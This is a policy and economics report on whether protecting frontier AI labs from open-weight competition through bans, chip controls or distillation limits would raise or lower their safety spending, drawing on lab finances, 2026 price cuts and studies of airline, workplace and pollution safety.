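# Would protecting frontier AI labs from open-weight competition raise or lower their safety spending?

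## Open-weight models and the proposals to restrict them

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Anyone with enough hardware can then download, run and modify the model without the developer's permission. Frontier labs are the companies that develop the most capable models. Most of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, keep the weights of their best models on their own servers and sell access by subscription or through an interface that a customer's software can call. Open and closed models compete for many of the same customers, and since the summer of 2026 officials in Washington have considered several measures that would weaken that competition.

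Some people think a lab protected from much cheaper open-weight rivals would have the money and time to develop AI more carefully. Others think it would grow complacent, or use the extra money and time to compete harder with the other labs.

Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, reserves the term "open source" for models whose makers release the training data and code as well as the weights, which few makers of strong models do. Mozilla, in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that came with the data recipe a strict definition of open source requires. Lambert's timeline of key open-weight releases begins with Meta's LLaMA in February 2023. From January 2025 to August 2026, every entry except OpenAI's gpt-oss is Chinese, with models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, MiniMax, Moonshot AI and Zhipu (also known as Z.AI). This is why American debate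 about open weights so often concerns China.

### How far behind the open models are

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first reached the open model's score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a common scale for comparing models over time. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Earlier open-weight flagships trailed by similar amounts at release: 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, and 95 for Moonshot's Kimi K3.

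The figure grows by a day for every day without a better open release. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. The figure also leaves out models the labs are running privately, so the true gap is probably longer. Mozilla, which campaigns for open AI, used other data and put the average gap at about four months. The gap is wider in hacking ability. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that Zhipu's GLM-5.3, the strongest open model on that measure, performs at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

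Raschka's two figures can be used to estimate roughly the effect of a policy that restricts only Chinese models. An American business that had to give up Kimi K3.1 Pro could switch to Ergo, and the labs' nearest open rival would be six months behind them instead of three. That is a real difference, but the labs would still have an open competitor.

Followers stay this close partly through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The follower sends the stronger model many questions, collects the answers and, where it can, the reasoning steps, and trains its own model to reproduce them. This takes much less computing power than building the abilities from scratch. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, believes distillation can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier but cannot get them past it. Developers everywhere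 routinely distil their own models, but the American labs object to rivals distilling theirs on a large scale. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, cites federal findings that major Chinese developers used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to do this.

### The forms a shield can take

In this report, a shield is any policy that reduces the competition frontier labs face from open-weight models, whatever its stated purpose. Officials, labs and legislators have discussed at least six kinds.

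- A ban on business use would forbid American companies to run certain models, in practice the Chinese ones. Governments can also do this in part, by keeping the models out of their own systems or out of the work of their contractors.
- Trade blacklisting would put the developers on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's register of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods and technology. A source told Axios, in *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI*, that this would effectively cut off American access. The case of Zhipu makes that doubtful. The company is already on the list, and anyone can still download its weights.
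- Liability for hosts would work through the cloud companies that run open models for customers who lack the hardware. Under an executive order that the White House considered in 2025, American companies could have hosted Chinese models only if they guaranteed their security and accepted liability for breaches. Few hosts could give such a guarantee for a model they did not train.
- Limits on distillation could be legal, such as sanctions on the companies that do it, or technical. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, describes one technical defence that Anthropic introduced in October: users can no longer alter the history of a conversation, which makes it harder to extract the model's reasoning in a form fit for training.
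- Chip export controls keep advanced processors from Chinese developers, who then train smaller models or finish them later.
- Licensing rules become a shield when they demand something that the publisher of weights cannot do, such as monitoring use or withdrawing a dangerous model.

A licensing rule can look neutral but still be harder on open-weight models. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its models Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that the company could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off worldwide. Anthropic could comply because the weights were on its own servers, whereas a publisher of open weights cannot recall copies from other people's machines. A safety test before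 release is easier to apply to both kinds of model, but it may still be harder for open models to pass if the testers assume that users will remove the safeguards. The House committees put the cost of removing them from Zhipu's latest model at a few thousand dollars of computing.

Officials defend nearly all of these measures on security grounds, so whom a measure affects is a better guide than its stated purpose to whether it is aimed at competition. A ban on business use and liability for hosts would restrict American customers and their suppliers but leave the models available to everyone else, including attackers. Whatever their purpose, both work by taking sales away from open models. Blacklisting is meant to do the same but is less reliable. Chip controls have a military purpose, and their supporters would want them even if no Chinese developer sold anything in America. The loss of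 competition is a side effect, possibly a large one. Measures against distillation are a mixed case, because the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, treats distillation as theft of intellectual property, and protecting intellectual property means protecting the firm that made the investment from those who would copy it. Licensing could serve security or limit competition, depending on how it is drafted.

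### The dispute over Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, and it matched the top American models in several areas. On 23 July, Stan (2026), in *White House*, reported that an official had accused the company of using banned Nvidia chips and distilling American models to build it. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disputed the accusation. The Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said sanctions were possible. In 2025, parts of the administration had pushed for blacklisting, host liability and similar steps, but colleagues who feared for innovation had stopped them. The idea of a ban came back after K3's release. The Decoder, in *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, summarises *New York Times* reporting that Bessent, the Commerce Secretary and the White House chief of staff spent weeks debating sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban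 on American cloud companies' dealings with the Chinese developers.

David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House on AI, wrote on X that the leading closed labs "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition". He was accusing them of regulatory capture, in which companies shape public rules to keep rivals out. A source close to the administration told Axios that the leading labs or their allies proposed a ban every three to five months. That claim rests on one anonymous account, and "their allies" is a broad category.

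On 24 July more than 200 companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, answered with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which Microsoft published. The signers argue that open weights create competition among model developers and among sellers of chips, cloud services and applications. They acknowledge that developers lose control of weights once they release them, but think relying on a few closed models is also dangerous, because each is a single point of failure that outsiders cannot inspect. On distillation, they ask for targeted legal remedies against unlawful copying rather than sweeping restrictions on the technique.

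Most of the signers had a stake in the outcome. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who trains or runs models, and DoorDash, the food delivery company, was using Chinese open-weight models. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, called the dispute a "cage fight" that was mostly about money and market power. Google and OpenAI also signed, although their AI businesses rely mainly on closed models. Anthropic was the only frontier lab to decline, as Axios noted in *Anthropic's lonely island*.

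Amodei replied on 27 July in a statement that Anthropic published. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open weights, and he called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argued that people who want to use a model for a cyberattack or a biological weapon are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses, so forbidding those businesses to use it would not stop attackers. Such a ban "would protect US AI companies from competition", which he said had never been his goal. He asked instead for tighter chip controls, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

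This is hard to reconcile fully with the *New York Times* account, in which OpenAI and Anthropic pressed for restrictions on Chinese rivals, unless "restrictions" means restrictions on chips and distillation. Those measures are also shields under the definition above. Amodei's reasons for them would hold even if Anthropic gained nothing, but it does gain. A frontier lab head who rejects the ban and supports the other two measures has given up the one that is easiest to attack as protectionism and perhaps the least effective as protection.

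The administration backed off and, according to The Decoder's summary, turned to making American models more competitive. In early August it settled on a framework under which developers can voluntarily submit advanced models for government review before release. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that open models would be exempt, and Axios's *What Trump's AI framework means for China* added that the text rules out any reading that would restrict open models after their release. The summer's one new federal scheme therefore put its burden on closed models instead of protecting them from open-weight competition. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that the administration seemed to fear a closed AI oligopoly more than Chinese competition.

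### Where policy stands in December 2026

American companies can still run Chinese open-weight models. The August framework, which remains unpublished, applies to closed models; Conner (2026) calls it a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*. The direct measures adopted so far are narrow. In October the Department of Homeland Security banned DeepSeek's technology from the IT systems of federal civilian agencies, according to a statement from the Select Committee on the CCP, *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026). A bill before Congress would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026). The House committees' report of 20 November makes twelve recommendations. According to Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws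 rebuke*, they include a bar on Chinese models in federal contract work and in sensitive functions of critical infrastructure, and a programme to build an American open-weight alternative. These critics of Chinese models therefore want more domestic open-weight competition.

The indirect measures have moved faster. In mid-November the Commerce Department issued a rule against renting advanced American chips from abroad. ABC News reported in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) that overseas data centres serving companies in China and some other countries must now identify their end users, and that chip sales to five countries with a high risk of diversion need case-by-case licences. People familiar with the matter told Reuters that Zhipu had fallen behind schedule on its next flagship model, partly because American labs had improved their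 defences against distillation (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, Reuters in The Business Times, 2026). Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power.

These accounts are anonymous, and Moonshot's delay is still hypothetical. Zhipu also released a smaller model the same week. But if Moonshot's interval doubled and no other open developer filled the gap, the lag on Raschka's measure could grow for up to six months longer before each new release. That would protect the labs more than a ban limited to Chinese models, which on the December figures adds about three months, and only in the United States. Some protection may also come from China. The House committees note that new Chinese licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate terms,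 and that the Chinese government has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models.

### What counts as safety spending

Safety spending is the money, staff and computing power a lab uses, and the delay it accepts, to reduce harm from its models. Delay counts because a finished model held back two months for tests earns nothing in that time, while rivals catch up.

Some of this spending goes to customer-facing safety, which is protection against harms that the paying customer notices, such as a coding agent deleting the wrong files or a support chatbot insulting people. The rest goes to third-party safety, which is protection against harms that fall mostly on people outside the sale, such as a cyberattack on a hospital or the loss of human control over an AI system. Customers will pay extra for customer-facing safety, but they may notice third-party safety only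 as refusals or higher prices, and some would pay to be rid of it. A lab under pressure from open models could therefore spend more on reliability and less on preventing catastrophe in the same quarter, and its total safety spending would not show the shift.

Protecting frontier labs from open-weight competition would also remove only one group of their rivals. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would still compete with each other, and at the top they are each other's closest rivals. Because each gains by getting ahead, they could keep racing, or developing faster than they would jointly choose, even without open-weight models.

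Protection could raise or lower safety spending in several ways. It could raise the labs' prices and profits, though they might not spend the gain on safety. It could raise their franchise value, the future profit a firm would lose if it failed or was shut down, which would give them a reason to take care. It could change how many labs stay in the race and the size of the prize, meaning the extra profit a lab expects from reaching a level of capability before its rivals. A longer lead, the time by which one developer's models are ahead of another's, could allow slower and more careful work if a lab chose to use it that way. But sheltered firms could grow complacent, and they might no longer face whatever pressure for safety customers exert when they can go elsewhere. The theory can be checked against what labs have spent so far and how they behaved after earlier open-weight releases. Governments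 could also make protection conditional on safety duties.

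## What open-weight competition does to a lab's prices and profits

Protecting frontier labs from open-weight competition can give them more money for safety only if it raises their profits, most obviously by letting them charge more. How much more they can charge depends on what their customers would otherwise buy.

### How a rival's price limits a lab's price

The most a lab can charge for a task is the price of the customer's next-best option plus the value, to that customer, of the lab's advantage over that option. Above that price the customer does better by switching. Each alternative implies its own limit, and the lab has to stay under the lowest one:

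highest price = the lowest value, across all alternatives, of (the alternative's price + the value of the lab's advantage over it)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a software company wants to find a fault in a large program. A cloud company will run an open-weight model on the task for $1. The lab's model does the job better, and the improvement is worth $2 to the customer, so the open model limits the lab's price to $3. A closed rival charges $2.50, and the lab's advantage over that rival is worth only $0.30, so the rival limits the lab's price to $2.80. Protecting the lab from open-weight competition would remove the $3 limit, but the price would stay the same because the closed rival already keeps it lower.

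Now suppose the task is sorting customer emails. The open model is nearly as good at this, so the lab's advantage is worth only $0.20 and the lab can charge at most $1.20. If the open model disappeared, the limit would rise to $2.80.

| Task | Limit set by the open model | Limit set by the closed rival | Highest price now | Highest price under a complete shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | $1 + $2 = $3 | $2.50 + $0.30 = $2.80 | $2.80 | $2.80 |
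| Easy | $1 + $0.20 = $1.20 | $2.50 + $0.30 = $2.80 | $1.20 | $2.80 |

Most of the protections under discussion are partial and would have a smaller effect than full protection. Under a ban on Chinese models alone, the email customer might turn to an American open model that costs $1.20 and is slightly worse. The lab's advantage would then be worth $0.40, and the limit would be $1.60. Chip controls could have the same effect without banning anything. If they delayed the next open release until the lab's advantage on easy tasks had grown from $0.20 to $0.60, the limit would again be $1.60.

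Profit also depends on how many customers stay. If the easy task costs the lab $0.50 to serve, it earns $0.70 on each sale at $1.20 and $2.30 at $2.80. The higher price earns more profit if at least 31 of every 100 customers keep buying. Some would stop, because sorting an email may not be worth $2.80 to them.

### Who uses open models, and who earns the revenue

In the example, a lab's gain from a shield depends on how much of its business resembles the easy task. The most useful evidence comes from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models through one interface. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) covers OpenRouter's prices and usage from May to September 2025 (summarised by MIT Sloan in *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?*). Closed models handled close to 80% of the tokens, the word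 fragments in which providers measure and bill usage, and took nearly 96% of the revenue. Those shares imply that a closed token cost six times as much as an open one, the same average price ratio that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports from the study.

Customers paid this premium even though open models had about 90% of the closed models' performance at release. The last 10% may have been worth a great deal to them, as in the hard task, or many of them may never have compared the two. Nagle and Yue estimated that moving demand to the best-value model would cut total spending by more than 70%, or about $25 billion a year worldwide, which suggests that much of the premium came from habit, contracts and trust. To the extent that it did, open models were holding prices down less than the example implies, and removing them would have raised prices less.

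Those figures are a year old. In *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, Tunguz found that open-weight models handled 69.1% of the tokens in a later snapshot of OpenRouter, and closed models 30.9%. He did not give revenue, but if closed tokens still cost six times as much, closed models would have received about 73% of it, down from 96%. This estimate is rough because the price ratio has probably changed since 2025, but it indicates that closed models lost a lot of business on the site.

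OpenRouter is a poor sample of the whole market. It accounted for about 1% of global spending on running models during Nagle and Yue's study, and Nagle noted that it attracts people who want to swap between models. A company with an annual Anthropic contract does not appear there. Tunguz himself, an investor, wrote that open models are still a fraction of overall use. Mozilla's 2026 report gives open models 20% of tokens and 4% of revenue, but these figures match Nagle and Yue's and may well come from the same data. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* cites a more recent Mozilla finding that usage of the most popular open-weight models rose by more than 90% in June 2026 alone.

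Some labs are more exposed to open-weight competition than others. In November 2025, programming made up 60% of the use of Anthropic's models on OpenRouter but only 5% of DeepSeek's, while roleplay made up 80% of DeepSeek's, according to figures in Tunguz (2025). Anthropic was selling mainly for work where a better model saves an engineer's time, and DeepSeek for work where a cheap model is good enough, so they barely competed. The overlap has probably grown since then, because open models have become much better at programming.

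Business customers are also slower to switch models than the developers on OpenRouter. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), a note for investors, puts the company's coding product, Claude Code, at 54% of the enterprise coding market. It argues that customers have built Claude Code so deeply into their testing and compliance systems that a better or cheaper model would not easily replace it. Anthropic's own figures are consistent with this. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company's net revenue retention was about 900% in September, meaning that existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year earlier.

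That growth in spending also gives customers a reason to look for alternatives. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (June 2026) quoted Matt Rogers, chief executive of Mill, calling the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential and, frankly, escalating". An AI consultant told Axios that a client had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month. A customer with a bill that large can afford to pay engineers to move its easier tasks to an open model, even if the move takes months.

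### What happened to prices in 2026

If open models limit prices mainly on easy tasks, closed labs should have cut the prices of their small, cheap models most, and in 2026 they did. *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (Woolf, 2026) lists the changes. OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Luna, a small model, in June at $1 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens. On 30 July, the same month Moonshot released Kimi K3, OpenAI cut both prices by 80%. OpenAI's announcement included a chart of quality against cost per task, and Woolf notes that Luna at its old price would have lost to DeepSeek V4 Pro. Six days before the cut, Anthropic had released its much larger Claude Opus 5 at $5 and $25, close to the price of OpenAI's comparable model.

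Another round followed on 22 September, when both labs released cheaper models. The Chinese financial news report *OpenAI和Anthropic开打“价格战”，同日推出“廉价模型”* (华尔街见闻, 2026) lists the new version of Luna at $0.10 for input and $0.50 for output, at least 90% below June's prices, and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 at $4 and $20, a cut of 20%. The two strongest closed models, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's Astra, both cost far more, at $10 and $50. The cuts were thus deepest where open models come closest to the labs' quality. In October, OpenAI priced its mid-range GPT-6.1 Terra at half its predecessor's rate and a tenth of Astra's, according to Yicai's *Anthropic交表同日，OpenAI新模型价格砍半* (吕, 2026).

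Both Chinese reports attribute the cuts to open-weight competition. 吕 traces the change to 2025, when OpenAI cut the output price of its reasoning model o3 by as much as 80%. Until then, it had mostly lowered prices along with model upgrades. The timing and pattern of the cuts support this explanation, but other explanations fit too. The labs were also competing with each other for customers. *What AI slowdown?* (Nolan, 2026) describes the September releases as a price war in which the two companies launched cheaper models within hours of each other. *The AI Price War Is Heating Up* (Hindustan Times, 2026) adds that both needed to show investors a sustainable business before selling shares.

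Lower costs could also explain part of the fall in prices. Anthropic spent $2.51 on computing and infrastructure for each dollar of revenue in early 2025 and 48 cents by the second quarter of 2026, according to *AI*, Parekh's (2026) newsletter post on the company's filing. A lab whose costs fall that fast can cut prices and still earn more. Separating these causes would require comparing prices before and after many open releases while adjusting for costs and closed rivals' launches, which none of these accounts does. Open models probably drove much of the fall in prices for the smallest models, where Luna and DeepSeek V4 Pro were direct substitutes, but there is much less reason to think they hold down the price of Fable or Astra.

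### Anthropic's finances and its competitors

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic applied to list its shares in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), and it added third-quarter results a week later. These are the most detailed accounts of a frontier lab so far. Anthropic's revenue grew from $386 million in 2024 to $4.6 billion in 2025, and reached $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026).

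The net loss for those nine months was $104 billion, but $94 billion was an accounting charge. Anthropic had raised money by issuing notes that convert into shares, and as the company's value rose, it had to record the increase in the notes' value as a loss, although it paid no cash. The operating result, which excludes this charge, is a better guide to whether a change in prices would matter. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. It attributed the swing mainly to $5 billion of computing power rented at short notice and a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations.

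The filing also shows that price reductions on new models and contractual discounts took about $600 million off revenue between the second and third quarters, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. That is about 3.5% of third-quarter revenue, and slightly more than the operating loss. Anthropic would have roughly broken even if it had kept its old prices and lost no sales, but it would have lost some, and open models were responsible for only part of the pressure on prices. On the other hand, the figure covers only one quarter's changes, and open competition may also have kept prices lower all along, which the accounts would not show.

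Suppose a fifth of Anthropic's revenue comes from easy tasks, and protection from open-weight competition lets it charge 50% more for them without losing customers. Both numbers are guesses, and the second is generous. The gain would be about $1.7 billion a quarter, enough to turn the third-quarter loss into a profit of $1.1 billion. But that is much smaller than the company's computing bill, available funds and spending commitments. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure that quarter (吕 2026, *Anthropic更新招股书*). At the end of September, it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. It has committed about $895 billion to future spending, nearly all of it on computing, with about $70 billion due within twelve months.

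Anthropic could therefore pay for more safety work today without protection from open-weight competition, whatever it would do with extra profit. OpenAI may have less money to spare. 吕 cites market reports that OpenAI could use up $278 billion in cash between 2026 and 2030, and it has cut the prices of its small models the furthest, so it would probably gain more than Anthropic if open-weight competitors disappeared.

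The competitive risks in the filings extend beyond open-weight models. *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic lists among its business risks that tighter regulation in the United States and other Western countries could let competitors elsewhere innovate and grow faster. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a larger worry. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's core plan as getting AI to speed up its own development, and the company as claiming that it will lose to its rivals if it fails at this. The rivals most likely to succeed first are other frontier labs, and protection from open-weight competition would not restrain them.

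Labs also face open-weight competition from within the United States. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst argues that Nvidia can offer strong open models at low cost because it mainly wants to sell chips, and that this could put pressure on Anthropic's prices. A ban on Chinese models would give Nvidia more customers.

### Whether the labs would compete the gain away

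Removing the open model from the easy task raises the limit on the lab's price to $2.80 only if the closed rival keeps charging $2.50. The rival might cut its price instead, because both labs would want the open model's former customers and could win them by undercutting each other. If the rival cut its price to $0.50, its own cost of serving the task, the lab could charge at most $0.80. That is less than the $1.20 it could charge when the open model set the limit, so the shield would not have raised its price. The shield raises the price of the easy task only if the rival charges more than $0.90.

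The September launches suggest that the labs would compete hard. So does the market's current concentration, as measured by the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of firms' percentage market shares and reaches 10,000 for a monopoly. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, puts the index near 1,150 for the use of frontier models, well below the 1,800 at which American agencies call a market highly concentrated. But that figure covers a dozen providers, some of which almost certainly publish their weights, and a complete shield would remove those from the market. If three equally large closed labs were left, the index would be 3,333. Akimitsu also cites economists who warn that concentration alone is a poor measure of market power, so neither number is enough to show how hard the remaining labs would compete.

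Frontier labs would be unlikely to cut prices all the way to cost, for two reasons. First, a lab that charged only what it costs to answer each request could never recover what it spent on training, and investors would eventually stop paying for the next model. Second, the labs are short of computing power. Anthropic rented $5 billion of it at short notice in one quarter, at prices well above those in its long-term contracts. A company struggling to serve its customers has little to gain by cutting prices to attract more. If former users of open models added demand faster than the labs could add data centres, prices would tend to rise.

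Labs would also lose part of the extra revenue to their suppliers, because they would bid against each other for scarce chips and data centres. Akimitsu finds the chip supply chain far more concentrated than the market for models, with an index of 4,174 for the fast memory that AI chips need and 8,100 for advanced packaging, which joins a chip's parts together. Suppliers in such concentrated markets can raise their prices when their customers have more to spend.

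The most likely outcome is between these extremes. A broad shield would raise prices for easy tasks by much less than the $1.60 in the example, and the labs would keep part of the increase. How much they gain depends on how much demand simpler models can meet, which CNAS's *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026) lists among the main uncertainties about the market.

### Whether the threat of entry would be enough

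Some economists would expect little change in prices even if open models vanished. According to the theory of contestable markets, a firm with no current rivals may still have to charge competitive prices to deter newcomers. If it charged more, a newcomer could enter, undercut it, take the profit and leave when the incumbent responded.

The threat of new entrants holds down prices only if a newcomer can recover its costs when it leaves the market. *Economic Incentives of Open Source Foundation Models* describes training costs as substantial and sunk, so a developer that gives up cannot recover them. An incumbent lab can cut its price on the day a new model appears, and potential entrants know this before they start training. If labs were protected from open-weight competition, the threat of new entrants could not be relied on to hold down their prices.

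Alderson, in *Open weights are quietly closing up*, acknowledges the problem but argues that open weights hold down prices in a similar way. If the labs raised prices fivefold overnight, he writes, a huge number of customers would switch. He is right about models that already exist. Someone else has paid for the training, so a cloud company needs only to download the weights and rent some chips, and it can rent the chips out for other uses if the business fails. Hosting is therefore close to what the theory requires. This also means that open models' small share of revenue understates their effect, because a customer who bargains for a discount by threatening to leave doesn't appear in the usage figures.

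As open weights age, they put less pressure on labs' prices, since customers compare them with ever better closed models. This pressure may weaken even if labs get no protection. Alderson points out that Meta has withheld the weights of its newest models and that Alibaba increasingly releases models first, or only, as a paid service. Bans and host liability would reduce the pressure faster, because they apply to weights that are already public. Chip controls and measures against distillation would leave those weights in use and raise labs' prices only gradually, as the next open release fell further behind closed models.

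## Whether higher profits are spent on safety

Even if protection from open-weight competition raised a lab's profits, the lab might spend the money on something other than safety. Research on what firms cut when money is short gives reason to expect that some of it would go to safety.

### Why a firm short of cash might cut safety first

A firm funds safety from its own earnings or from lenders and investors. When both sources are scarce, it has to cut something, and safety is easy to cut. *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) explains that cutting safety spending saves money at once, while the benefits of that spending, such as fewer stoppages and lawsuits, arrive over years. It adds that serious accidents are rare, so a manager can't easily show investors what the spending bought. A firm short of cash may therefore turn down even safety projects that would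 pay for themselves. One of the paper's examples is the explosion that killed 15 workers at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005. The US Chemical Safety Board blamed it partly on a decision, made under pressure to cut costs, not to replace a worn valve.

Much of this applies to AI. A lab that spends three months checking whether its model could help an attacker has little to show customers, even if the work prevents an attack. If open-weight competition left the lab short of money, the lab would probably cut this kind of work early. It might resume the work if protection from that competition raised its profits.

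Higher profits will raise a lab's safety spending only if the lab wants to do more safety work than it does now and a lack of money is stopping it. A firm that sees no reason to prevent a harm won't start preventing it just because it has become richer.

### Airline profits and accidents

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, followed 35 large American passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986. She compared each airline's accidents with its operating margin (profit before interest and tax as a share of revenue) in the previous year, because accidents can themselves reduce profit in the year they happen. She also adjusted for the number and length of flights, foreign and Alaskan routes, the airline's experience, and the general improvement in safety over the period. A margin 7.6 percentage points higher (one standard deviation) was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents. For an airline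 with the average record of the early 1980s, that means 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42.

When Rose compared each airline only with its own record in other years, the estimated effect of profits on safety became larger and more precise. This is fairly good evidence that money itself affects safety, and that the link isn't just due to good managers making airlines both profitable and safe.

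Golbe (1986) had earlier found little connection between airlines' finances and their accidents. According to Rose, the early studies covered the domestic flights of the trunk carriers, the established national airlines, over short periods before the government deregulated fares and routes in 1978. Accidents are so rare that a small sample can easily miss a real effect. When Rose split her own data into ten-year periods before and after deregulation, her margins of error doubled.

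The two results may also conflict less than they seem, because Rose found no clear effect among large carriers either. At small carriers, each extra percentage point of margin went with 2 to 3% fewer accidents. Her accident data are too noisy to prove that the groups differ, but her data on incidents (hazardous events short of an accident) show a clear difference. From 1981 to 1986, an extra point of margin went with 4 to 8% fewer reported incidents at small airlines and 2 to 3% fewer at medium-sized ones, while large airlines reported slightly more incidents when they were more profitable. Airlines report their own incidents, so some of this difference could reflect how willing they were to report. Rose suggests it may also have arisen because the largest carriers had easier access to money or because the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) watched them more closely.

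Airline deregulation itself is a closer parallel to ending protection from competition. Before 1978 a federal board suppressed price competition among airlines, and in a later review Rose describes the worry that their good safety record had depended on this protection. But in her 1990 data she found no increase in accident risk after deregulation. The FAA's safety rules stayed in force throughout, so this suggests that airlines could lose protection from price competition without becoming less safe while a regulator set minimum standards. Frontier labs have no regulator with comparable powers over safety.

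Higher profits may not always improve safety, even at the airlines that respond to them. According to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates*, Madsen studied 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007 and found that they were safest when their financial results were either much better or much worse than in the recent past. If accidents are most likely when an airline is close to its financial target, a modest gain in profit could make a struggling airline less safe by moving it closer to that target.

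### Cash, injuries and pollution

Cohn and Wardlaw matched injury records from 2002 to 2009 for 25,380 American workplaces to the accounts of the 2,251 companies that owned them. Firms that are short of cash differ from other firms in many ways, so comparing the two groups doesn't isolate the effect of cash. To isolate it, the researchers identified three events that changed companies' cash for reasons unrelated to safety.

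- In 2004 a one-off tax holiday let companies bring foreign profits home at a tax rate of 5.25% instead of 35%.
- In 2007 and 2008 lenders stopped lending freely, which hurt companies whose debts happened to fall due at that time.
- Swings in the oil price changed how much money oil companies had for their other businesses.

In all three cases, injuries fell when companies gained cash and rose when they lost it. A one-standard-deviation change in cash flow changed the injury rate by 8.4 to 11.9% of its average. Cohn and Wardlaw tested whether debt affected this response only in the tax and oil cases, and in both it was stronger at companies with more debt.

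Those percentages are for a very large change in cash, about 15% of a company's assets. The tax holiday gave the affected companies access to profits worth about 4% of their assets, and on Cohn and Wardlaw's figures it lowered injuries by only about 2.4%. The tests also have weaknesses. Injury rates at the companies with debts due in 2008 were already moving differently from the comparison group's, and the oil test depends on 150 workplaces owned by 19 companies. Still, the three events were unrelated, and it would be a coincidence if separate errors had produced the same result in all three.

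An employer bears part of the cost of an injury through insurance, lost output and the higher wages that dangerous jobs command. Pollution mostly hurts outsiders, so it is closer to third-party safety. Xu and Kim (2022), in *Financial Constraints and Corporate Environmental Policies*, studied how access to money affects the amount of toxic chemicals that listed American companies release. They used the same tax holiday, changes in the value of property that companies can borrow against, and surges of mutual-fund money that temporarily raised share prices. In their own summary, they report that easier access to money cut toxic releases by 8 to 18%.

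So extra money can reduce harm to third parties, but the polluters had legal reasons to spend it that way. Xu and Kim describe companies as weighing the cost of cleaner production against possible legal liability, and moving money towards areas where air quality fails federal standards and penalties are heavier. Companies in those areas released 30% less pollution on average. Finances affected small polluters much more than large ones, which regulators watch closely, and mattered more where enforcement was weak, because closely watched companies have to control their pollution whatever their budget.

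It is hard to predict from size alone how frontier labs would use higher profits. They are large, like the airlines and polluters whose behavior hardly changed with their finances. But if regulation kept those firms steady, labs under looser oversight could behave more like the small firms that did respond. Labs could also spend none of the extra money on safety if they expect no penalty for the harm they cause.

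### Chinese imports and American factories

Cheap Chinese goods put pressure on American manufacturers much as cheap open-weight models put pressure on frontier labs. McManus and Schaur (2016), in *The effects of import competition on worker health*, estimate that this pressure raised the risk of injury by 13% at the smallest plants. They used the growth in American imports from China from 1996 to 2007 and the injury records that American plants reported to the federal safety agency. Imports can grow because American demand is rising, which might affect injuries directly. To avoid this problem, they used the growth in Chinese exports to eight other rich countries, which mainly reflects changes in China.

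In their 2014 working paper, which covers about 172,000 plants, McManus and Schaur found that average import growth over five years added 13 percentage points to the growth in injury rates among the smallest tenth of plants and 10 points at the median plant. They found no significant harm at plants with more than about 250 employees. The same pattern appeared when the United States made its low tariffs on Chinese goods permanent in 2001, and the effect at the smallest plants was about 6 points.

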